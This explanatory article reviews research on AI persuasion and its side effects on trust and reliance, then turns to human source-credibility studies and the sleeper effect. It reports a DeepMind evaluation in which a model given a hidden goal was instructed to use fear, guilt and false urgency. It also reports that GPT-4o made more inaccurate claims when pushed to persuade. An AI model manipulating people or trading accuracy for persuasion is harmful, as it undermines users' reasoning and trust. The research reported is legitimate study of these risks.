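# Side effects of AI conversations beyond the targeted belief

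## What an AI persuasion test measures and what it leaves out

Researchers study AI persuasion to learn how conversations with AI systems change what people believe and do. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large amounts of text and can hold a written conversation. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct an LLM to argue for one side of a question on a topic such as immigration or housing, then measure how far the people who talk with it move towards that side. The target belief is the opinion or factual belief that the LLM is meant to change.

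A conversation with an AI can also have secondary outcomes, which are any changes it causes in a person apart from the target belief. The person may trust AI more or less than before, come to like the assistant, change their mind about a topic that never came up, or become more willing to follow the assistant's advice next time. Researchers on AI persuasion have recorded some of these changes, usually in passing, but have seldom treated them as results.

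### The standard experiment

An AI persuasion test is usually a survey with a conversation in the middle. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Each participant got one issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. Participants were then randomly assigned to talk with an LLM instructed to persuade them of a fixed stance, to read a 200-word message written by an LLM, or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations could last up to ten turns, and participants could stop after two and still be paid, but the average was seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same three statements again, gave reasons for any change, answered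 some questions about the conversation and read a debriefing that explained the study.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end. The control group is needed because people's answers can change between two askings even when nobody argues with them, either because they think the question over or because they move the slider carelessly. Random assignment should make this drift about equal in both groups, so subtracting one average from the other removes it. The first rating mainly makes the estimate more precise. By this measure, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5. A conversation with an earlier version of GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model.

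The researchers followed up with participants a month after the first experiment. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a ten-point effect would have shrunk to about four points.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI, but only as background information, alongside age, party and political knowledge. In some conditions they gave the models this answer to use in tailoring their arguments. They did not measure trust as an outcome, and the article does not report whether nine minutes with a persuasive LLM left people trusting AI more or less, or whether they followed an AI's advice more readily afterwards.

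In written conversation, the best models of 2026 persuade people more effectively than expert humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used much the same design, with human persuaders as rivals. The AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had picked the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI also raised more real money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. Its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Five to ten months later, among the people who answered a follow-up survey, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish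 from zero.

Participants in that study also rated how strong their partner's arguments were, how much they had learned, whether they felt understood, whether they enjoyed the talk, and how human the partner seemed. Slowing and shortening the AI's messages lowered the scores for argument strength and learning by about 12 points and those for feeling understood and enjoyment by 6 or 7, but raised the score for seeming human by 7.5. These ratings measure how the partner came across. They provide little evidence about trust in AI because nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so those who thought better of the partner had no particular reason to think better of AI.

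### Adding behaviour and the model's conduct

Because people can agree with a cause and do nothing for it, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign a real petition, on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a control group that talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling, persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

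The more awkward finding for the standard design is that how much a conversation changed opinions did not predict how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero (1 would be a perfect correlation). With so few versions and strategies to compare, and little difference in signatures between the strategies, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. If opinion change is such a poor guide to action on the same issue, it seems unwise to infer anything from it about trust, which is less closely related. The researchers recorded how much people felt they had learned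 and which feelings and intentions the conversation had prompted. Their main article mentions no measure of trust in AI or of later reliance on it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a broader evaluation from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, rather than influence through evidence and sound reasons. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked with a model that had the hidden goal but not those instructions. The control group turned over cards with one-sided information and did not talk with an AI. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements.

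Participants then faced decisions that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, give part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake money on an investment strategy, or trade some of the bonus for a trial of a supplement. They learned in the debriefing that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented. In the policy studies, 46% of those who began on the opposite side from the model switched sides after talking with the model that had not been told to manipulate, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. For petitions the gap was narrower, at 39% against 34%. In the investment studies, 60% staked their money, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the health studies, the same model was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

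The other addition measures what the model did. A second LLM checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model without that instruction. These counts are rough, since the judging model matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately hard cases, but the gap is wide. Even so, the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds or how many signatures they won in the policy studies. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less belief change. A count of manipulative cues therefore can't replace a measure of effect, just as an opinion score can't replace a measure of behaviour.

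Akbulut and colleagues recorded something like trust in AI. After the last decision, participants answered questions labelled generalised trust, although most of the items were about whether AI will be useful or is a threat. The researchers took no earlier measurement, but they had randomly assigned participants to the chatbot or the cards, so comparing the groups' final answers would have given an estimate of how the conversation affected their view of AI. The results section does not include this comparison.

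Participants also rated the chatbot itself. When asked whether its "main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself", people in the policy studies gave an average of 3.5 out of 5 to the model instructed to manipulate them and 3.6 to the one without those instructions. The control group read cards and had no chatbot to rate, so these ratings only allow comparisons between chatbots. One behavioural measure, advice-seeking, recorded whether people wanted to see a human adviser about the choice they had just made, so it does not test later reliance on the chatbot.

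### What the secondary outcomes are

Suppose a person has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argued for a new high-speed railway. The target belief is their opinion of the railway. General trust in AI is their trust in AI systems as a class, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating on a scale. Trust in the assistant is their trust in the particular chatbot they talked to. These two kinds of trust can easily differ, since plenty of people presumably think AI is unreliable on the whole but make an exception for the system they use at work. Perceived warmth is how friendly and well-intentioned the chatbot seemed, and perceived competence is how able and knowledgeable it seemed.

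All of these are opinions that the person holds. Reliance, by contrast, means acting on the assistant's advice when making a decision. It can differ from stated trust, since someone in a hurry may follow a chatbot's recommendation while doubting it, and someone who says they have great faith in AI may still check every answer. Later deference is reliance on a new question after a previous conversation. For example, the person might return next week to ask about a pension and take the chatbot's recommendation. An experimenter would need to determine whether they would have done so without the earlier conversation about railways. Spillover is a change in beliefs the conversation did not discuss, such as the person's view of fuel taxes.

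In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) measured general trust in AI before and after a political conversation, which few persuasion studies do. At least half of their 3,208 American participants first read a short warning that LLMs can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced belief change by about 48%, but trust in generative AI was 0.8 points lower on a 100-point scale than without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a warning can make people much harder to persuade with little change in their reported trust in AI. They may have become warier of the particular chatbot they used, which a question about AI in general would not measure. Because both groups talked with a persuasive LLM, the comparison shows how the warning affected trust, but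 not how the conversation did.

Different kinds of trust in the same assistant may have opposite relationships with persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade*, a 2026 study of how far an AI could shift people's confidence in experts, participants with more trust in the AI's competence shifted more, and those with more emotional trust in it shifted less. These are associations, and the participants may have differed in other ways, but an average of the two kinds of trust would have shown almost no relationship with persuasion.

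### Why a score for the target belief can err in either direction

The argument for measuring secondary outcomes is based on repeated use, and it doesn't require those outcomes to be interesting in themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument.

1. People talk with the same assistant many times.
2. Each conversation may change how the person sees the assistant.
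3. How the person sees the assistant may govern how far the next conversation moves them.
4. If so, part of a conversation's influence shows up only in later conversations, where a test that stops at the target belief cannot find it.

The first step is hard to dispute, given that more than 700 million people were already using ChatGPT every week in 2025, but experiments rarely reproduce it. Most participants in the contest with human experts held several conversations, but the researchers adjusted for the number of earlier conversations in their statistical model, and participants did not know who or what their partner was from one conversation to the next.

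The ratings are suggestive evidence for the second step. In the DeepMind evaluation, people who talked about supplements rated the model's helpfulness 2.7 out of 5 when it had no instructions to manipulate and 3.2 when it did. People who talked about policy rated it above 4 in both cases. So the same model left very different impressions depending on the conversation, but the ratings don't show whether such impressions last until the next visit.

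The third step has a long history in research on human speakers. In that research, the effect of a message depends partly on source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy the audience thinks the speaker is. Orchinik and Rand cite two earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI changed their views less after talking with it. The argument predicts this result, but distrustful people may be harder for anyone to persuade.

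A test that measures only the targeted belief can underestimate a chatbot's effect over time. Suppose the conversation about the railway moves a person 10 points and also leaves them with more trust in the chatbot, so that a conversation about taxes the following week moves them 13 points instead of 10. The extra three points are an effect of the first conversation, but a test that ended with the railway question would miss them. Jones and colleagues say such trust could grow through frequent use, finding the assistant accurate in some field, or becoming attached to it. An assistant that has spent a year helping someone with spreadsheets starts a political conversation with trust that an anonymous chatbot in an experiment does not have.

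But suppose the person looks up one of the chatbot's figures on the railway and finds it false. The talk about taxes might then move them only four points. The first score would be too high, because it was measured before the person had a chance to discover the error. An assistant set up to score well on a single conversation may give its users more reason to doubt it later. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with plenty of information, which was the most persuasive instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

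Whether users notice is less certain. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Jones and colleagues found that people learned to rely less on a consistently wrong assistant only when someone showed them the right answers. Programmers get that kind of correction when their code fails to run, but voters mostly do not. For political conversations, an underestimate may therefore be more likely than an overestimate, at least where the assistant makes a good impression.

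A single conversation of a few minutes with a chatbot may hardly change someone's trust in AI, given everything else they hear and experience of it. But for someone who has several conversations a day, small changes could add up before they wear off. How fast the changes wear off therefore matters as much as how large they are. The known decay of persuasive effects, from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months, concerns attitudes to policies, not attitudes to the assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk with AI, and they ask for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

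## Experiments on human speakers: how credibility works and how a message changes it

Trust gained in one conversation can make the next one more persuasive only if people give more weight to speakers they think well of, and a speaker's arguments change what people think of the speaker. Psychologists have tested both ideas on human speakers since the mid-twentieth century. They have far better evidence for the first, partly because experimenters usually fixed the speaker's reputation in advance and afterwards asked participants only about their views on the topic.

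### The same article from two authors

In earlier studies of reputation, researchers mostly showed people a statement with a name attached and asked whether they agreed, so the answers might have been reactions to the name alone. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) instead had Yale students read whole articles, with the author's name at the end, and then asked for their opinions without mentioning the author.

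The students first filled in what looked like a national opinion survey. Among many other questions, it asked for their views on four topics and had them rate a long list of authors and publications from "very trustworthy" to "very untrustworthy". Five days later the senior experimenter came to their history class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four articles. Each article had a version for and a version against, with the same number of facts and nearly the same material. Each version appeared under a trusted name for some students and a distrusted name for others. Attendance was optional, and the main results come from the 61 students who were present every time, out of 223 who provided some data. Those 61 read four articles each, which gave 244 readings.

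The table shows the percentage of students who had called each source trustworthy beforehand. Net change is the percentage of readings after which a student had moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage after which a student had moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* (94.7%) | 22.6% | A mass-circulation picture magazine (5.9%) | 13.3% |
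| Whether an atomic submarine could be built yet | The physicist Robert Oppenheimer (93.7%) | 36.0% | *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper (1.3%) | 0.0% |
| Whether the steel industry caused the steel shortage | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* (80.9%) | 22.9% | An anti-labour newspaper columnist (17.0%) | −3.8% |
| Whether television would close cinemas | *Fortune* magazine (89.2%) | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist (21.2%) | 16.7% |
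| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The overall gap of 16.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of it came from the topics of submarines and steel. On cinemas, the gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*. The results for single topics are rough because each figure is based on only 25 to 36 readings.

Students learned about as much from the sources they distrusted. They answered 84.0% of the factual questions correctly after articles from trusted sources and 81.5% after the others, so they had evidently read both but accepted less of what the distrusted authors concluded. Four weeks later, the gap in opinion had nearly closed. Because the experiment had no articles from a neutral source, it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name increased an article's influence or *Pravda*'s reduced it. Hovland and Weiss attributed the gap mainly to students rejecting the distrusted sources.

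### Expertise, trustworthiness and the limits of a good name

In the 1953 book *Communication and Persuasion*, Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley divided credibility into expertise, which is whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness, which is whether the speaker is likely to tell it. An accountant who has stolen from clients may be expert but not trustworthy. The pairs of sources at Yale mixed the two. Readers could suppose that *Pravda*'s writers knew about submarines and still expect them to lie, while a gossip columnist writing about cinemas might be honest but know nothing about the business.

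*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of this research. In studies that varied only the speaker's credibility, the more credible speaker usually persuaded people more. In studies that also varied another factor, such as the content of the message or the type of audience, the more credible speaker persuaded people less under some conditions.

One such condition is an audience that already agrees. In *The Persuasive Effect of Source Credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978), people who already favoured a new consumer protection agency supported it more after hearing a moderately credible speaker argue for it than after hearing a highly credible one. The likely reason is that listeners can leave the argument to a highly credible speaker but think of further reasons themselves when the speaker is less credible, and people tend to find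 their own reasons convincing.

The effect of credibility also depends on how much the listener has at stake. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had students listen to a proposal for a compulsory final examination. Students who thought the examination was ten years away responded mainly to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class, while those who thought they might have to sit it themselves responded mainly to the quality of the arguments.

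A speaker's credibility also tends to matter less when the audience learns who the speaker is only after the message, although Hovland and Weiss printed the names at the end and still found that credibility made a large difference.

Extra trust in an AI assistant should make it more persuasive on average, but these exceptions suggest that the size of the effect depends on the question. It may be large when someone asks casually about a policy that barely affects them, and very small when the same person is checking a mortgage offer line by line. A researcher who finds that a conversation raised trust by five points therefore can't tell how much it raised the assistant's later influence without testing that too.

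### Warmth and competence

Credibility research began with speakers and audiences, but psychologists studying how people judge one another more generally have found a similar pair of qualities, warmth and competence. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal Dimensions of Social Cognition*, argue that people look for these two because they want to know whether a stranger means them well and whether the stranger can act on those intentions. They define warmth to include friendliness, sincerity and helpfulness. People tend to judge warmth sooner and give it more weight, presumably because a stranger's skills matter less until they know the stranger's intentions.

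The two judgements often differ. When Fiske and colleagues asked Americans how society views various groups, respondents said that elderly people are seen as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but not very warm. A single scale from bad to good would have put both groups somewhere in the middle and hidden this difference.

Competence is close to what persuasion researchers call expertise. Warmth matches trustworthiness less closely, because how friendly people are doesn't determine how honest they are, so later researchers split warmth into sociability and morality. The ratings in AI persuasion studies also measure different qualities. Akbulut and colleagues asked whether a chatbot's main priority was to help, which is a question about its apparent intentions. Hackenburg and colleagues asked how much people had learned, which has more to do with competence.

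People also treat evidence about warmth and competence differently. Even liars tell the truth most of the time, so a run of honest statements proves little, while one clear lie can be enough to judge someone dishonest. For competence, success counts more than failure, because a person who can't play the piano won't give a fine performance by accident. Fiske and colleagues conclude that perceived warmth is easier to lose than perceived competence and harder to regain. A well-informed speaker with an obvious agenda might therefore seem more competent but less well-intentioned after one conversation.

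### How a claim changes the opinion of the speaker

Hovland and Weiss also had the students rate the sources' trustworthiness before and after reading the articles, and found no significant change. They reported this in a footnote, because it mattered to them only for ruling out one explanation of the delayed results.

This result is weak evidence that messages don't affect their sources' reputations. *Pravda* and Oppenheimer were already famous, so one short article was unlikely to change either's reputation much. The average across all readers could also have hidden opposite changes, if readers who disagreed with an article came to think less of *Fortune* and readers who agreed came to think more of it.

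The students who already shared an author's position were more likely to call the presentation fair. For trusted sources, 78.3% of them did so, compared with 57.9% of the other students. For distrusted sources, the figures were 60.5% and 51.9%. Rozenberg Quarterly's textbook *Being Human* describes credibility as working in both directions, since people who like a message and find that it fits their beliefs are also more likely to believe that it came from a credible source.

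In 1955, Charles Osgood and Percy Tannenbaum tried to predict the size of such changes. Schramm (1960) reprinted a shortened version of their article in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. Their principle of congruity assumes that people find it simplest when speakers they like support things they like and attack things they dislike. A speaker who endorses something the listener dislikes upsets this arrangement, which the listener can restore by thinking better of the thing, worse of the speaker, or both.

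Osgood and Tannenbaum measured opinions by asking people to rate speakers and ideas on scales between opposite words, such as good and bad or fair and unfair. This gives each speaker or idea a score from −3 to +3, where 0 is neutral. Their prediction then takes three steps.

1. Find the rating at which the speaker would fit the claim perfectly. If the speaker endorses the claim, this is the claim's own rating. If the speaker attacks it, it is the same number with the opposite sign. Do the same for the claim, using the speaker's rating.
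2. Subtract the current rating from the fitting one. The result is the pressure to change, and it is always the same size for the speaker and the claim.
3. Divide the pressure in inverse proportion to how far each rating is from zero, so that the stronger opinion moves less.

Write *s* for the listener's rating of the speaker and *c* for the rating of the claim. When the speaker endorses the claim, these steps give:

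change in speaker's rating = |*c*| ÷ (|*s*| + |*c*|) × (*c* − *s*)

change in claim's rating = |*s*| ÷ (|*s*| + |*c*|) × (*s* − *c*)

Suppose a listener rates a local politician +1 and a plan to close the library −2, and the politician then endorses the plan. Either rating would have to move three points to match the other. Because the plan's rating is twice as far from zero, it takes one-third of the pressure to change, and the politician's takes two-thirds. The politician therefore falls two points and the plan rises one, so both end at −1.

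A test that measured only the listener's opinion of the library would show a gain of one point. But suppose the politician returns the next week to defend another plan, which the listener rates −2. The first speech lowered the listener's rating of the politician to −1 and removed most of the politician's influence, so the second speech raises the new plan by only a third of a point and lowers the politician's rating to about −1.7.

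Other starting points give very different results:

| Speaker before | Claim before | What the speaker does | Speaker after | Claim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | Endorses it | −1 | −1 |
| +3 | −1 | Endorses it | +2 | +2 |
| 0 | −2 | Endorses it | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | −2 | Attacks it | +2 | −2 |
| +3 | −2 | Attacks it | +2.6 | −2.6 |

A much-admired speaker can improve listeners' opinion of a mildly unpopular claim while losing little esteem. When listeners have no opinion of the speaker, all the pressure falls on the speaker's reputation, which rises or falls while their view of the claim stays the same. Osgood and Tannenbaum's example is an unknown professor who wins esteem by speaking out against moral depravity. In the last row, the speaker loses a little esteem by attacking something listeners don't dislike enough. Osgood and Tannenbaum thought this would happen to President Eisenhower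 if he denounced Egyptian control of the Suez Canal.

All these figures apply only if the listener believes the speaker really holds the position. Someone who hears that Eisenhower supports communism would naturally doubt the report. Osgood and Tannenbaum therefore reduced the predicted changes when a liked speaker endorses a disliked claim, with larger reductions for worse mismatches. The politician and the library plan are such a case, so both ratings would probably stop short of −1.

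Later tests gave the theory mixed support, which was weakest for its predictions about opinions of the speaker. McEwen found that opinions of a topic changed more as the theory predicted when the message was worded as strongly as the opinion it addressed. Opinions of the speaker did not show this pattern, perhaps because participants had rated the speaker they were meant to admire lower than the experiment required. Tedrick tested the formula on word combinations and found an average error of 0.75 scale points per assertion, which is larger than some of the changes in the table. A rival model predicted the ratings significantly better.

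The theory also doesn't account for the speaker's arguments. In its formula for an endorsement, a listener's opinions of the claim and the speaker must move in opposite directions. Yet someone who hears a surprising and well-supported case for closing the library may think better of both the plan and the politician. The worked case is best taken as showing how persuading listeners could lower their opinion of the speaker, while experiments are needed to measure how much each opinion changes.

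### Speakers who argue against expectation

Listeners judge a speaker partly by how the argument compares with what they expected to hear. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966), people read a criminal's views on how much power prosecutors should have. The criminal had almost no influence when he argued for less power, but he was about as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for more, which was plainly against his own interest.

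Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) proposed in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* that listeners look for the cause of a speaker's position. One possible cause is knowledge bias, where the speaker is sincere but sees only part of the picture because of a particular background or commitment. Another is reporting bias, where the speaker knows better but shades the message to please an audience. If either explanation fits, the message is poor evidence about the world. Otherwise, the most likely reason for the speaker's position is that the facts support it.

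In one experiment, students read a politician's speech against a company that was polluting a river. The speech persuaded students more when they had learned that the politician's background or audience was pro-business than when they had learned it was environmentalist. They also thought the politician was less biased when the speech's position was unexpected. The politician seemed less sincere when the speech matched what the audience wanted to hear.

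These experiments are better evidence than the tests of congruity theory that a message can change its speaker's credibility, because the same words raised or lowered it depending on what the reader had learned beforehand. They also show why such a change may be reasonable, since someone who argues against their own interest gives the listener information about their honesty.

### What carries over to a machine

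People can rate a chatbot for warmth, competence and trustworthiness as easily as they rate a politician. It is harder to say whether the ratings work the same way, because much of the theory concerns motives, and people have different ideas about the motives of machines. *Pravda* had an obvious reason to mislead American readers, but users who think about a chatbot's motives at all might attribute them to the chatbot itself, its maker, or whoever wrote its instructions.

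In some recent experiments, people changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI than when they thought they were talking to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes these studies, which Tomaino published with Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was another participant and others that it was an AI chatbot. In fact, an LLM wrote every reply, with instructions to argue for the opposite of whatever the participant believed.

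They also argued back less. Their messages contained less open disagreement, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said this was because it could not really hold an opinion or its position was hard-coded. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't bother trying when they think they can't. This leaves them more open to persuasion, because arguing back makes people produce reasons for their original view, which strengthens it.

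The wording of participants' messages doesn't establish this on its own, since people who are already being persuaded will naturally say "but" less often. Changes to the set-up provide better evidence. Participants who were told that the AI could be persuaded argued with it more, and its advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the goal of persuading their partner. When participants received a message they could not answer, the AI lost its relative advantage, as we would expect if the advantage depended on people choosing not to argue.

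It is uncertain how far the finding extends beyond questions like the best time to exercise, on which few people have fixed views. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which talking with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. The label also cannot explain why AI beat expert debaters in the contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, because participants did not know what they were talking to. In ordinary use, an AI may well benefit from the label and from the speed and length of its messages.

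Tomaino's explanation doesn't require people to find the AI more credible. A person can stop arguing with a chatbot because arguing seems pointless, and end up agreeing with it without trusting it any more than before. The beliefs people expressed in the pilot studies even seem like reasons for distrust. By the reasoning of Eagly and colleagues, listeners should discount a hard-coded position because it reflects what the programmers chose and is little evidence of the best time to exercise. Participants evidently didn't discount it enough to cancel the effect of arguing less. This is another reason not to infer that people trust an assistant because it persuaded them.

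Beliefs about motives may also change which messages work. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, a series of experiments with 1,668 people published in *Psychological Science*, is based on the idea that artificial agents seem to lack goals and intentions. People therefore attend more to how such an agent does something than to why, and this affected whether they complied with its messages. If people see no intentions in a machine, its perceived warmth may depend mostly on its manners, or on what they think of the company behind it. A clear falsehood that would make a human speaker seem dishonest might make a chatbot seem merely faulty and less competent.

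Congruity theory makes a simpler prediction, which does not depend on users attributing motives to the assistant. In most AI persuasion tests, the assistant argues for something the participant opposes, so participants should think somewhat less of the assistant even as they move toward its position. This drop should be largest among users with no settled opinion of the assistant. Research from the University of Michigan fits this prediction, since Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues. People who begin undecided have less disagreement to hold against the assistant. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that their trust in AI could rise even when the AI argued for a conspiracy theory.

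## The sleeper effect: when a doubted message gains influence later

When Hovland and Weiss questioned their Yale students again four weeks after the articles, the trusted authors had lost most of their advantage. The students now agreed less with those authors, and on some topics they agreed more with the distrusted ones. Psychologists call a delayed rise in the influence of a doubted message the sleeper effect. A discounting cue is whatever made people doubt the message, such as an unreliable source, a warning or a later correction.

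A test of AI persuasion that ends with the conversation would miss such a rise. Suppose someone finishes the conversation about the high-speed railway convinced that the chatbot was pushing an agenda. Their opinion of the railway hardly changes that day, so the attempt to persuade them is recorded as a failure. If their distrust of the chatbot then fades sooner than their memory of its arguments, their opinion may change weeks later.

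### An army film and a forgotten source

The name comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949) asked soldiers for their opinions five days or nine weeks after showing them an army propaganda film, and compared them with soldiers who had not seen it. Viewers and non-viewers differed more after nine weeks than after five days. This was a surprise because persuasion usually fades. The researchers offered four explanations, and later work mostly took up the idea that people forget the source of information sooner than the information itself. A soldier who had dismissed the film as propaganda might remember its account of the war but forget who had made it.

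Hovland and Weiss tested this idea with trusted and distrusted authors. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) later calculated how much agreement with the distrusted authors had risen over the four weeks. They used a standardised effect, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small. The rise was 0.32 for the steel shortage, 0.28 for atomic submarines, 0.14 for antihistamines and 0.13 for cinemas. The distrusted author had at first persuaded almost nobody about steel or submarines, so there was more lost influence to recover on those topics. With so few readers per topic, none of the four rises is distinguishable from zero by itself.

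Most students could still say who had written the articles, which counted against the theory that they had forgotten the source. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed dissociation, in which people remember both the message and its source, but the link between them weakens, so the arguments come to mind without the reason for doubting them. Kumkale and Albarracín point out that the recall figures combined topics that showed a rise with topics that did not, so the students who changed their minds could still have been the ones who forgot the source.

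Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded some participants of the distrusted source just before asking for their opinions again. Agreement with the message fell by 0.21 among people who got the reminder and rose by 0.11 among people who did not. The reminder seems to have restored the source's effect, which is what we would expect if people had stopped connecting the source with the message. But neither change is distinguishable from zero, and a reminder would also work on people who had forgotten the source completely.

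### Absolute and relative forms

Researchers used the name "sleeper effect" for two patterns. In an absolute sleeper effect, a message from a doubted source gains influence over time. It might move opinions by 5 points at first and by 8 points a month later. In a relative sleeper effect, the gap between the doubted message and the same message from a trusted source shrinks, even if the doubted message gains nothing. For example, the doubted message might hold at 5 points while the trusted one falls from 20 to 10, which narrows the gap from 15 points to 5.

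Other patterns can be mistaken for an absolute effect. If a control group that read nothing also moves 3 points in that month, the rise from 5 to 8 can't be attributed to the message. If the source is so repellent that the message first moves people 5 points in the wrong direction, a later return to zero means only that the backlash has worn off.

The relative sleeper effect is less dramatic, but it should still worry anyone who relies on distrust for protection. In the example, knowing about the bad source reduced persuasion by 15 points on the first day but by only 5 points a month later.

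### Failed replications and the procedures that worked

By the early 1970s, experiments had produced the relative form fairly often and the absolute form hardly at all. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes an unpublished review by Thomas Cook that covered 13 experiments and found little evidence of an absolute effect. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) then ran seven tests with 656 people and found no evidence of one. Capon and Hulbert (1973) thought the effect was so unreliable that researchers would do better to assume it did not exist.

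Gruder and colleagues (1978) replied that most of these experiments had given the effect no chance to appear. They set out four requirements:

1. The message must persuade people well when it has no discounting cue.
2. The cue must cancel that persuasion completely at first.
3. The cue and the message must come apart in memory before the second measurement.
4. They must come apart early enough that the message still has some influence left.

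To meet these requirements, Gruder and colleagues had students read a long article against the four-day working week and underline its important arguments. The discounting cue came at the end and could be a note saying the article's conclusion was false, or pushy phrases meant to make readers resist by telling them that any intelligent person had to agree. Students then rated how trustworthy the source was before giving their own opinion.

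The results of their second experiment, as Kumkale and Albarracín recalculated them, closely match the second requirement. The middle column compares students who got the message and the cue with students who got no message. The last column shows how much the first group's agreement changed later.

| Discounting cue | Effect of message and cue at first (*d*) | Later change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Note calling the conclusion false | 0.40 | 0.05 |
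| Pushy phrases | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Note restating the conclusion and calling it wrong | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Pushy phrases and a note calling the conclusion wrong | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Pushy phrases and a note restating the conclusion and calling it wrong | −0.02 | 0.39 |

The later rise was larger when the initial doubt was stronger. Some of this pattern must be a statistical artifact, because both columns use the same first measurement. A group that scores low the first time by chance will seem to have resisted the message and then recovered. Still, the two strongest cues produced rises that are hard to attribute to chance. In their first experiment, Gruder and colleagues tested a message about letting drivers turn right at a red light. It persuaded readers despite its cue and showed no later rise.

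Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments to find out which parts of this procedure mattered. In the first 16, 478 people in total read short messages on a computer and gave their opinions later in the same session. Some messages praised fictitious products and were attributed to either the manufacturer or the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Others argued about policies, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. In the first four experiments, the source appeared above the message, and the results showed only the relative form of the sleeper effect.

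The seventh experiment found an absolute rise when the manufacturer's name appeared two screens after the message, but the twelfth, an almost exact repeat, did not. Of the 26 tests on the computer, five found a rise too large to put down to chance, and in four of these the cue came after the message. The average effect was 0.065 when the cue came after the message and −0.016 when it came before or alongside it. Meeting one requirement also interfered with meeting another. When participants had to write down the best argument in each message, the messages became more persuasive but the source stopped making a difference, so the messages had no lost influence to regain.

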